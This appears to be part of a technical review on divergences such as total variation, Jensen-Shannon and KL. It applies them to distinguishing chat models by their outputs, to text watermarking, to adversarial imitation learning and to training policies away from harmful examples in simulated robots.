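### From a classifier's accuracy to a distance

As in the earlier guessing game, no classifier can tell two equally likely sources apart with an accuracy above (1 + TV)/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves this limit in a form known as Le Cam's lemma, and shows that a classifier reaches it by always picking the source under which the text is more probable. If a classifier has accuracy a, TV must therefore be at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 95% implies a TV of at least 0.9.

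Many experiments involve more than two models. If Aᵢ is the set of texts that the classifier attributes to model i, the TV between models i and j is at least Pᵢ(Aᵢ) − Pⱼ(Aᵢ), the share of model i's texts in that set minus the share of model j's. Averaging this over all ordered pairs of k models gives

average TV ≥ (ka − 1)/(k − 1).

### Five chat models

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave all five the same prompts from UltraChat, a large collection of dialogues, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the average TV between two of these models is at least 0.96. They also trained a classifier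 for each pair.

| Pair | Accuracy | TV is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek | 97.2% | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o and Grok | 97.7% | 0.954 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 98.7% | 0.974 |
| Grok and DeepSeek | 98.7% | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 99.3% | 0.986 |
| Grok and Gemini | 99.4% | 0.988 |
| Claude and Gemini | 99.6% | 0.992 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 99.6% | 0.992 |
| Claude and Grok | 99.7% | 0.994 |
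| Gemini and DeepSeek | 99.9% | 0.998 |

Every bound is above 0.9, which is the TV between the harmful policy B and the policy that always refuses. With 2,000 test responses per pair, the margin of error on the lowest bound is about 0.014, too small to bring it down to 0.9. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the accuracy also implies a JS of at least 0.685 out of a possible 0.693, the same bound as for the harmful copy that nearly always says "Okay" first. These figures pool the responses to many prompts, which cannot increase TV, so the TV averaged over individual prompts is at least as large.

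Much of the difference is superficial. A classifier that saw only the first token of each response was right about half the time, partly because GPT-4o often opened with words such as "Certainly". When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each response, accuracy was still 88.9%. When they replaced all the text with "xxx" and kept only formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%.

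Style accounts for only part of the difference. Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite every response and trained new classifiers on the results. Their five-way accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting cannot create a difference between the models, so the originals must also have differed in what they said. After summarising, the average TV was still at least 0.47.

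A low accuracy, however, doesn't show that two policies are close. Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's responses when it always took the most likely token with its responses when it sampled at random. The classifier was right only 59.6% of the time, which gives a TV of at least 0.19. But on a single prompt that calls for a long answer, the true TV is close to 1, because the first method always gives the same answer and random sampling will hardly ever reproduce it word for word.

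### Newer models and closer relatives

The same holds for more recent models. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to recognise five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) from texts of 90 to 220 words. It was right 99.7% of the time, so the average TV between families was at least 0.996. Accuracy fell to 74% when both the subject matter and the model versions were new to the system. The new versions may still be as far apart as the old ones, as the system may just have learned cues that no longer applied.

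Some language models can identify the source of AI-written text without any special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 labs, and asked other models to name the author without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though several recent papers had found that AI writing is becoming more uniform. For the other eight labs, it was right 20% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the models tested, named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models released in 2026. But a model can't name an author it doesn't know about, so these failures are weak evidence about the distance between models.

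Models with a common origin are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier that reached 81% accuracy on eight models from different families, but only 61% to 72% on pairs of Llama models. The bounds for the Llama pairs are therefore 0.23 to 0.44. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 80.4% accuracy in identifying a model's family and 49.6% in identifying the individual model.

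Shared training data can also make models more alike. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, which reduced the accuracy of telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that classifiers can still tell apart models trained on identical data with better-than-chance accuracy, and that the order of the training data has a relatively strong influence on how distinguishable the models are.

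How well classifiers can tell models apart also depends on the task. In the experiments by Modarres and colleagues, eight-way accuracy was 95% when the models gave arguments or advice, but 36% when they rewrote a text and 39% when they combined given sources, two tasks in which the prompt fixes much of the answer. *Beyond Via* (2026) studies another constrained task, polishing the abstracts of academic papers. Its classifiers were right about 80% to 90% of the time when distinguishing between two models and about 60% of the time with four.

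### Small differences add up over a long text

Two models can be nearly identical at each token and still be far apart over a whole response. Let p and q be their distributions for one token, and define the overlap as

ρ = Σ √(p · q),

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have disjoint supports. The smaller of two probabilities is never more than the square root of their product. Since the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV, it follows that TV ≥ 1 − ρ. If the tokens are independent, the overlap of n tokens is the product of the separate overlaps, and so

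TV over n tokens ≥ 1 − ρⁿ.

Suppose each token is a choice between two words. One model picks the first word 50% of the time and the other picks it 64% of the time. Then ρ is 0.99, and an observer learns very little from one token about which model produced it. But 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is less than 0.007, so over 500 tokens the TV is above 0.99.

In real text, each token depends on the ones before it. The bound still holds if the overlap is at most ρ after every possible beginning, because each new token then multiplies the overlap of the text so far by at most ρ. This condition often fails in practice, because both models may give nearly all their probability to the same next token, for instance in the middle of a quotation. Such a token adds almost nothing to the distance. If only one token in ten is a real choice, a 500-token answer contains 50 choices and the bound drops to 0.39. This is probably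 part of why classifiers do badly on rewriting tasks.

Speculative sampling, a method for speeding up text generation, gives a practical measure of how much two models differ at each token. A small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. As *TVP* (2026) notes, the probability of accepting a token is 1 minus the TV between the two models' next-token distributions. An acceptance probability of 90% would usually count as close agreement, but it means a TV of 0.1 per token, so ρ is at most √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995. If the probability were 90% in every context and each model wrote 500 tokens on its own, the TV between their distributions over whole texts would be at least 0.91.

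Chakraborty and colleagues reach a similar result from the TV of a single sample, δ. They take the event on which the two distributions differ most and count how often it occurs in n independent samples. The two counts become easier to distinguish as n grows, which gives

TV over n samples ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2).

In the two-word example δ is 0.14, and 500 tokens give a bound of 0.985, slightly weaker than the 0.994 from the overlap formula. The number of samples needed grows with 1/δ², so halving δ requires about four times as much text. Chakraborty and colleagues use the result to argue that machine text can be detected whenever its distribution differs at all from that of human text, given enough samples. They also extend it to dependent samples, which generally requires more of them. In one of their experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised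 the probability that it ranked a machine-written example above a human one from 73% to 97%.

### A watermark that users don't notice

Watermarking deliberately makes a model's text statistically recognisable. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google built into its Gemini chatbot. At each step, a secret key and the last four tokens determine a set of random scores, each 0 or 1, for every possible next token. The system draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament between them, using a different score to decide each round. Anyone with the key can then compute a text's average score, which tends to be higher if the text is watermarked.

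In a single round between two different candidate tokens, the winner has a score of 1 with probability ¾, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. A token in ordinary text has a score of 1 with probability ½. The overlap between these two distributions is 0.966, so if the two candidates always differed, 200 tokens would bring the TV to at least 0.999 for someone who knows the key. The experiments usually used 30 rounds. Detection works less well on short texts and on prompts to which the model nearly always gives the same response.

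Dathathri and colleagues tested whether users noticed the watermark by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, human ratings of correctness, helpfulness and three other aspects of quality did not differ significantly.

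Thumbs-up rates are a crude measure of what a model does, but there is also a mathematical guarantee. In the version Google deployed, the probability of any given response, averaged over all keys, is the same as without the watermark, so the probability of a harmful response is also unchanged on average. With a fixed key, a harmful model watermarked this way could be almost at the maximum TV from the original on long answers and would typically do just as much harm.

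### Why a high score is weak evidence of safety

GPT-4o and Claude have a TV of at least 0.986, although nobody aimed to make them differ. So if a developer wants a chat model to be unlike a harmful one, measuring a TV of 0.95 between them on long, open-ended answers isn't evidence of safety. An off-the-shelf model from another company would probably score about as well, whether or not it was safe. There is also little left to optimise, since a developer who started from Claude and used GPT-4o as the model to avoid could raise the TV by at most 0.014.

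When a developer instead trains a model away from its own earlier version, the distance starts at zero. An increase then shows that the model has changed, but not that the change has anything to do with harm. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and then varied the strength of the update. The stronger the update, the more easily a classifier could tell the model from its original.

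Short or tightly constrained outputs are another exception. If a system can only answer "yes" or "no", two ordinary models may be close together, so the distance between them can still grow. The same could be true of dangerous requests if both models give the same stock refusal. The experiments above mostly used everyday prompts, so they don't establish how common this is. But if the models explain their refusals in a few hundred words of their own, small differences in wording can again bring the TV close to 1.

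## What does the choice of divergence change when a system imitates good behaviour?

A learner that imitates an expert starts far from its target, so a bounded divergence may already be near its maximum when training begins. Small improvements then barely lower the divergence, so the learner gets little information about which changes help.

### How a discriminator becomes a reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the learner to give a high probability to the action the expert took in each demonstrated state. This minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's actions and the learner's, averaged over the states the expert visited. Cloning needs no trial and error, but it doesn't train the learner for states the expert never reached.

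In adversarial imitation, the learner also acts for itself. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the method that Ho and Ermon introduced, repeats three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy, and the program records the state-action pairs it visits.
2. The discriminator trains on these pairs and the expert's. For each pair it outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert.
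3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using −log(1 − D) as the reward for each pair.

Suppose the expert visits a pair u times as often as the learner does. The optimal discriminator gives D = u/(1 + u), so the reward is log(1 + u). At u = 3, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. The reward is therefore highest for the pairs the learner visits least relative to the expert. Once the learner visits every pair as often as the expert, D is ½ and the reward is the same everywhere, so the learner can't increase its reward by visiting different pairs.

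Other reward formulas lead to other divergences. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) puts several existing methods in a common form and introduces a new one, FAIRL.

| Method | What it compares | Divergence | Reward at ratio u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | Actions, in the expert's states | Forward KL | none |
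| GAIL | State-action pairs | JS | log(1 + u) |
| AIRL | State-action pairs | Reverse KL | log u |
| FAIRL | State-action pairs | Forward KL | −u log u |

The entry for AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) is disputed. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that the entry holds only for a simplified version of AIRL, because the original discriminator includes the policy's own action probabilities. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) instead derives AIRL from an upper bound on reverse KL.

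Adversarial methods often do much better than cloning when there are few demonstrations. This could be due to the divergence or to matching the expert's states as well as its actions. In experiments on simulated robots, Ghasemipour and colleagues found that matching the states contributed most.

### When the discriminator is too good

GAIL takes its design from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In theory, the discriminator should be as good as possible, because its loss measures the JS divergence only when the discriminator is optimal. In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that the cause was saturation.

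Researchers trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's loss quickly fell towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images looked very good. The lowest loss any discriminator can reach is 2 log 2 − 2 JS, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, so a loss near zero means that JS is near its maximum of log 2.

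A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image of 12,288 values can produce only images that lie on a thin sheet, of at most 100 dimensions, in the space of all possible images. Real photographs probably lie on another thin sheet. Two such sheets normally meet in a set that has zero probability, much as two lines in a plane cross at a single point. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that JS is then exactly log 2 and KL is infinite in both directions, however close together the sheets are, so replacing JS with KL would not help.

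They also prove that the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. Let ε be the discriminator's distance from a perfect one, in both its values and its slopes, and let M be an upper limit on how strongly the images respond to changes in the generator's weights. The gradient is then smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% of M at ε = 0.01. In the experiment with frozen generators, the gradients shrank "in the best case" by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps.

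A common workaround is to have the generator maximise log D, which stays steep when the discriminator is confident. Arjovsky and Bottou show that, with an optimal discriminator, each update then follows the gradient of reverse KL minus twice the JS divergence. Because the JS term is subtracted, it pushes the two distributions apart. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL with log D as its reward, and the same algebra applies there.

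The theorem on vanishing gradients doesn't carry over directly to imitation. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that a GAIL policy receives a reward for confusing the discriminator, whereas a GAN's generator receives a gradient through it. But the effect is similar. In GAIL, a state-action pair that the expert never visits receives a reward of log(1 + 0) = 0, whether it is a near miss or completely wrong. If all the learner's actions receive the same reward, reinforcement learning provides no basis for choosing between them. As Arenz and Neumann note, GANs in practice update the discriminator only slightly in each round to avoid this. The method probably works partly because a discriminator that isn't fully trained still scores near misses above complete failures.

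### Irrelevant differences in imitation

An irrelevant difference can keep JS at its maximum however well the learner behaves. Suppose every recording of an expert robot shows a light-coloured gripper and every recording of the learner shows a dark one. Then JS is log 2 whatever the learner does. If the gripper's colour is visible in only a fraction q of the frames, regardless of behaviour, then

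JS = q log 2 + (1 − q) · JS of the behaviour alone.

At q = 0.99, going from the worst possible behaviour to a perfect copy of the expert lowers JS only from 0.693 to 0.686.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) studied this problem with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. People steered the arms by hand to record 100 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. A second version added irrelevant blue and green blocks. Ordinary discriminators reached perfect accuracy on this version by memorising where the blocks started in the demonstrations. The learner couldn't fool them because it doesn't control where the blocks start.

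Two checks support this explanation. Ordinary adversarial imitation did much better when training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations. The discriminator also classified 25 new demonstrations as produced by the learner.

The remedy, TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples of what it should ignore. The first ten frames of an episode contain almost no task behaviour, so anything that separates the expert's early frames from the learner's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, which makes it unlearn the difference.

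The table compares TRAIL with a strengthened version of GAIL. Both end each training episode early, before successful behaviour becomes common in the learner's data. An agent scores one point for each step, out of 200, in which the block is lifted. The figures are the approximate best scores in the first 12 hours of training. Image distortion means random changes to the camera images, such as cropping, rotation and added noise.

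| Task | Image distortion | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | no | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored six times as high as GAIL when image distortion was used, but both failed without it. TRAIL also solved the task when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the learner's, while GAIL's performance got worse.

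Żołna and colleagues also tested complete saturation by replacing the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. Learners trained this way scored about half as much as TRAIL on the simple task and made no progress with the extra blocks. They probably learned something because their training data also included the demonstrations, so they could learn to value the states that appear there.

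The problem can get worse as the learner improves. Early on, a discriminator can recognise the learner by its clumsy movements. Once the learner lifts blocks as well as the expert, only irrelevant differences are left, so the reward becomes uninformative. This is why both methods in the table stop episodes early. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead adds a penalty meant to steer the discriminator towards features that still identify the expert outside the training data.

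### When the expert has more than one route

The choice of divergence also matters when JS is not near its maximum but the learner can't copy the expert exactly. Ke and colleagues describe an expert who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. If the learner's steering follows a bell curve of fixed width, which has only one peak, the learner can go left, go right, or aim between the two and hit the tree.

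Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because it heavily penalises omissions. Reverse KL is mode-seeking. It heavily penalises additions but lets the learner drop some of the expert's routes.

The simplest test by Ke and colleagues has three actions, treated here as left, right and straight ahead. The learner can either take the same one of the expert's two actions every time or follow a compromise that mixes all three in fixed proportions. Suppose the compromise is 30% left, 30% right and 40% straight into the tree.

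| Divergence from the expert | Always left | Compromise | Lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | ∞ | 0.511 | Compromise |
| JS | 0.216 | 0.164 | Compromise |
| TV | 0.5 | 0.4 | Compromise |
| Reverse KL | 0.693 | ∞ | Always left |

Only reverse KL selects the policy that never crashes, though JS and TV also select it once the compromise policy hits the tree more than half the time. Ke and colleagues also computed the exact divergence of every policy available in a small grid world with an undesirable square in the middle. Forward KL and JS again selected a policy that mixed the expert's routes unsafely, while reverse KL selected one route. Because they compared exact values for every available policy, better estimation or optimisation wouldn't have changed these choices.

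Reverse KL can also filter out an expert's rare mistakes. A learner that always follows a route the expert takes with probability p has a reverse KL of log(1/p). If the expert does something harmful once in a hundred runs, always copying the harmful behaviour gives a reverse KL of 4.6, and never copying it gives 0.01. But if half the demonstrations are harmful, both choices give 0.693, and the learner's starting point may determine which one it adopts.

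The evidence for reverse KL is weaker on larger simulated robot tasks. It achieved higher reward than GAIL on three tasks and about the same on three others. The demonstrations came from a trained policy that did each task only one way, so they didn't test the argument about multiple routes. Ke and colleagues also had to mix some of the true reward into both methods to train them reliably.

### Does the divergence matter if the learner can match the expert?

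Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, tried the method of Ke and colleagues on four simulated robot tasks. With the original reward formulas, forward and reverse KL failed on every task because the policy gradients exploded. Under forward KL, the reward is e^(v − 1), where v is the discriminator's raw output, so an output of 20 gives a reward of about 180 million.

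Arumugam and colleagues changed the formulas so that the reward always lies between 0 and 1 and extreme values occur only in the discriminator's loss. They then compared forward KL, reverse KL, TV and the original GAN objective, using 20 demonstrations and ten random seeds. The learning curves differed, but all four produced optimal or nearly optimal policies on every task. With a single demonstration, forward KL and TV did slightly better than GAIL.

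The differences were larger when the learner was given only the expert's states and had to infer the actions. No divergence was best on every task. Forward KL and TV were clearly better than the others on one task, reverse KL on another, and the GAN objective and TV on a third. On the hardest task, every divergence fell well short of the expert.

A result about language models helps to explain why the choice of divergence mattered so little in the easier setting. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that forward and reverse KL have the same gradient, to first order, when the learner is already close to its target. For example, if the target is (0.5, 0.5) and the learner is at (0.51, 0.49), both divergences are 0.00020. With the learner at (0.9, 0.1), as in the first section's example, forward KL was 0.511 and reverse KL was 0.368. The argument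 extends to other f-divergences whose f is smooth at a ratio of 1, which excludes TV because its f has a kink there. The choice therefore matters mainly when the learner starts far from the expert or cannot match it.

### Distilling language models

In distillation, a student language model learns to match a teacher's next-token distributions. The student is often much smaller than the teacher and can't copy it exactly, so the choice of divergence has visible effects.

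Zucchet and Linderman measure these effects by the student's entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They prove that a student trained to an optimum of forward KL has an average entropy equal to the teacher's plus the remaining KL divergence. Ordinary pretraining also minimises a forward KL, with human-written text as the teacher, and the formula closely fitted the OLMo 2 family of language models. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models tend to give probability to text outside the data's support, which is the language-model counterpart of steering between two safe routes.

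Training a student model with reverse KL usually lowers its entropy, unless the teacher is too hard to imitate. Zucchet and Linderman distilled each of three larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. This held for all three teachers, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training texts. The choice of divergence had two to three times as much effect as the source of the texts, but they ran each setting only once.

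Papers disagree about which divergence produces the better student. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent studies often report better results with reverse KL, and links this advantage to large vocabularies and students much weaker than their teachers. *KDFP* (2026) describes students trained with reverse KL as accurate but possibly lacking in diversity.

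This loss of diversity can compound in self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that has also seen feedback on the task. In Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry experiments, reverse KL made entropy collapse, because each student became the basis for a narrower teacher. Accuracy differed by only a few percentage points across the settings they tried in which entropy didn't collapse.

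Many distillation programs use a generalised JS divergence that moves between the two KLs. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) writes it for a teacher T and a student S as

JS_β = β · KL(T‖M) + (1 − β) · KL(S‖M), with M = βT + (1 − β)S.

JS_β is ordinary JS at β = ½. Dividing it by β and letting β go to zero gives forward KL, and dividing it by 1 − β and letting β go to 1 gives reverse KL. The bound on the rescaled divergence rises gradually as β approaches either limit. For example, when T and S have disjoint supports, JS_β/β is 1.39 at β = ½ and 5.6 at β = 0.01, and it grows without limit as β approaches zero.

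Saturation is probably a smaller problem in distillation than in imitation from camera images. The usual distillation objective compares the student's and teacher's next-token distributions, which normally overlap a good deal. But a JS divergence between whole responses could be close to its maximum for the same two models, because small differences at each token add up over a long text.

### What a small distance guarantees, and for how long

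Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, calculate how much total reward a learner can lose relative to the expert. Let R be the largest reward, positive or negative, in a single step. The effective length of a run is H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If behavioural cloning achieves an average KL of ε in the expert's states, the loss is at most

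2√2 · R · H² · √ε.

If GAIL achieves a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) of ε between the occupancy measures of the imitator and the expert, the total loss in reward over H steps grows only linearly with H. The average reward per step can differ by at most 2R times the total variation distance (TV), where R is the largest absolute reward per step, and TV is at most √(2 JS). The total loss is therefore at most 2√2 · R · H · √ε.

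With R = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the bound for GAIL is 2.8, on a scale where total rewards run from −100 to 100. The bound for cloning is 283, which is wider than the scale and so guarantees nothing. Cloning would need a KL divergence of 0.00000001 to get the same guarantee as GAIL.

Cloning has the weaker bound because one mistake can take the learner into states the demonstrations don't cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Xu and colleagues use an example with three states, two of which the agent can never leave, to show that the H² can't be improved in the worst case. They don't claim that GAIL is always better, since its bound helps only if training reaches a small JS divergence.

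A developer also has to establish that the distance is small. A discriminator that can't tell the learner from the expert may be too weak, or trained on too few demonstrations. Xu and colleagues find that simpler discriminators generalise better from limited data, but only richer ones can rule out a large loss of reward. The same trade-off applies to TRAIL, because its guarantee can't cover differences that its discriminator has been trained not to detect.

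Guarantees about average reward can also be too weak for rare disasters. If the total variation distance between occupancy measures is 0.01, the learner can spend one percentage point more of its time on harmful steps than the expert does. Over an effective length of 100 steps, that is an average of one extra harmful step per run, so the bound allows a catastrophe in every run if a single harmful step is enough to cause one.

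Limiting the probability that any harm occurs during a run requires comparing whole runs. Ke and colleagues show that the TV between runs of T steps is at most T times the average TV between the learner's and the expert's actions, in the states the learner visits. At an average TV of 0.0001 per action, the probability of harm can rise by at most one percentage point over 100 steps, but over 10,000 steps the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. For a language model each token is a step, so the bound allows a student within 0.001 of a safe teacher at every token to give a harmful 500-token answer up to half the time.

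## What happens when a system is trained to move away from bad examples?

A system can learn from examples of bad behaviour to avoid it, and in simulated robots this can greatly reduce harm. But nearly every method that works also gives the system an anchor, meaning something acceptable to copy. Most of the improvement disappears if the anchor is removed or contains a lot of bad behaviour.

### UNIQ's objective

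UNIQ, the avoidance method from the first section, learns only from recorded runs, some labelled undesirable and the rest an unlabelled mixture of good and bad. Hoang and colleagues choose a policy π and a reward function r together, so as to minimise

E_B[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) + ψ(r).

E_B[r] is the average reward of the bad policy B, and E_π[r] is the average reward of the learner's policy π. H(π) is the entropy of π, and ψ is a convex penalty that keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

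To see why this maximises a distance, hold the policy fixed and look for the best reward function. The terms that contain r have the minimum −ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_B), where ρ_π and ρ_B are the occupancy measures and ψ*(t) is the largest value that ⟨r, t⟩ − ψ(r) can take for any r. The best policy is therefore the one that maximises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_B) + H(π).

Hoang and colleagues print a minus sign before the entropy here, but their own objective implies a plus.

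The penalty determines which distance this is. With ψ(r) = ¼ E_B[r²], the best reward for each state-action pair is 2(ρ_π/ρ_B − 1), and ψ* is the chi-squared divergence χ²(ρ_π‖ρ_B). A pair that the learner visits three times as often as B gets a reward of 4, and a pair that it never visits gets −2. Hoang and colleagues say they chose chi-squared but print the penalty as t − t². That function is concave, and minimising it would push rewards towards infinity, so the formula is presumably a misprint. Their program also averages the penalty over the unlabelled data, so the occupancy measure of those data replaces ρ_B in the denominator of the divergence.

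UNIQ trains the reward function and the policy toward the same goal, whereas GAIL trains them toward opposite goals. Hoang and colleagues therefore call UNIQ's problem cooperative. The best reward function rewards the learner for anything it does more often than B, so the objective alone does not rule out the harmful copy from the second section.

### How cloning limits the learner

The last step of the method does much more to rule it out. UNIQ represents the reward through a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and sets V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over actions. It then trains the policy to maximise

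Σ exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) · log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the unlabelled data. This is behavioural cloning with a weight on each recorded action.

The solution is proportional to μ(a|s) · exp Q(s, a), where μ is the policy behind the unlabelled data. Hoang and colleagues leave out μ, which is correct only if the data contain every action equally often. Suppose the recorded drivers brake 20% of the time in some state and accelerate 80% of the time, and exp Q(s, a) is eight times as large for braking as for accelerating. The learner then brakes with probability 1.6/(1.6 + 0.8), or two thirds. An action that nobody recorded has zero probability, however far it would take the learner from B.

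### What the bad examples add, and what they can't

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ in Safety-Gym, a set of simulations where a robot earns reward for doing a task and incurs a cost for unsafe events such as collisions. A run counted as undesirable if its total cost exceeded a limit, which was 25 in the tasks below. The unlabelled data always contained 1,600 runs from a policy trained without regard to cost, plus 1,600, 400 or 100 runs from a safer policy.

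One comparison is with SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same problem. SafeDICE in effect subtracts the bad runs from the unlabelled mixture by giving them a negative weight, and then imitates what is left. It therefore minimises a distance, whereas UNIQ maximises one. The table shows the average cost, with the average return (the reward earned) in brackets.

| Task | Share of safer runs | Cloning all unlabelled data | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
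| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Button | 50% | 92.9 (25.9) | 66.5 (23.0) | 12.2 (8.8) |
| Point-Button | 20% | 118.7 (29.2) | 114.6 (28.8) | 19.1 (10.3) |
| Point-Button | 6% | 130.9 (30.6) | 128.6 (30.3) | 55.5 (14.9) |
| Car-Goal | 50% | 43.4 (32.0) | 36.4 (29.8) | 15.4 (21.0) |
| Car-Goal | 20% | 52.0 (34.1) | 50.5 (33.5) | 31.0 (27.9) |
| Car-Goal | 6% | 56.2 (35.2) | 55.5 (35.1) | 53.1 (34.3) |

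UNIQ had the lowest average cost in all 12 settings of the full experiment. In the first row, plain cloning and UNIQ copy from the same runs, and UNIQ's only extra information is the bad examples, which reduce the cost from 92.9 to 12.2.

The return also falls by about two thirds, so part of the reduction in cost could come from the robot simply doing less. A policy cloned only from the safer runs had a cost of 29.1 and a return of 16.4 on this task, or 1.8 units of cost per unit of return. The ratio was 1.4 for UNIQ and 2.9 for SafeDICE, so UNIQ isn't just less active. On an easier task, Point-Goal, the clone had a slightly lower ratio than UNIQ.

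The rest of the table shows how much the anchor matters. Hoang and colleagues argue that in theory the result does not depend on the quality of the unlabelled data, because a classifier corrects for how often each state-action pair appears in them. But in Car-Goal, UNIQ's cost rises from 15.4 to 53.1 as the safer runs become rarer, and when they make up 6% of the data, UNIQ does barely better than cloning everything. This is probably because weighted cloning can only choose among the actions in the data.

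Two further experiments removed parts of the anchor. When Hoang and colleagues took the policy directly from Q, without cloning, its performance fluctuated much more and was unstable across tasks. When they trained on the bad runs alone, using either UNIQ's objective or simply lowering the probability of the recorded bad actions, the results were inconsistent and the learner failed to find a correct policy.

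With a suitable anchor, a system can learn to avoid bad behaviour from very few bad examples. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and a fifth of the unlabelled runs came from a safe policy. Given a single bad run, UNIQ had a safety cost of zero and a return of 2,755, almost the same as the safe policy's 2,751, while SafeDICE had a cost of 576.

A low average cost can also hide bad runs. In Point-Goal with 50% safer runs, UNIQ's average was 23.5, just under the limit, but its average over the worst tenth of runs was 101, slightly higher than SafeDICE's 95.

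### Good and bad examples in one objective

A developer who has some good demonstrations can put the anchor into the objective itself. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, introduce ContraDICE, which minimises

KL(ρ‖ρ_G) − α · KL(ρ‖ρ_B),

where ρ, ρ_G and ρ_B are the occupancy measures of the learner, the good data and the bad data. The weight α sets how much avoiding the bad data counts relative to copying the good.

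Subtracting one convex function from another usually gives an objective that is hard to minimise. Here, however, both KL terms contain the same expression, Σ ρ log ρ, so the objective equals

(1 − α) Σ ρ log ρ + Σ ρ (α log ρ_B − log ρ_G).

The first sum is convex in ρ when α is at most 1, and the second is linear. At α = 1, only the second sum remains, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log(ρ_G/ρ_B). When α is above 1, the objective is concave and the standard solution method no longer applies. Hoang and colleagues chose KL because other f-divergences don't cancel in this way.

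If the environment allowed any pattern of visits, the best one for α below 1 would be

ρ ∝ (ρ_G / ρ_B^α)^(1/(1 − α)).

Suppose the good demonstrators act safely 80% of the time and the bad ones 10% of the time. At α = 0, the learner copies the good data and is safe 80% of the time. At α = ½, the weights are 0.8²/0.1 = 6.4 for the safe action and 0.2²/0.9 = 0.044 for the harmful one, so the learner is safe 99.3% of the time. Training away from the bad data has removed most of the good demonstrators' mistakes. The learner gives zero weight to behaviour that never appears in the good data, so it excludes the harmful copy unless a good demonstrator produced it.

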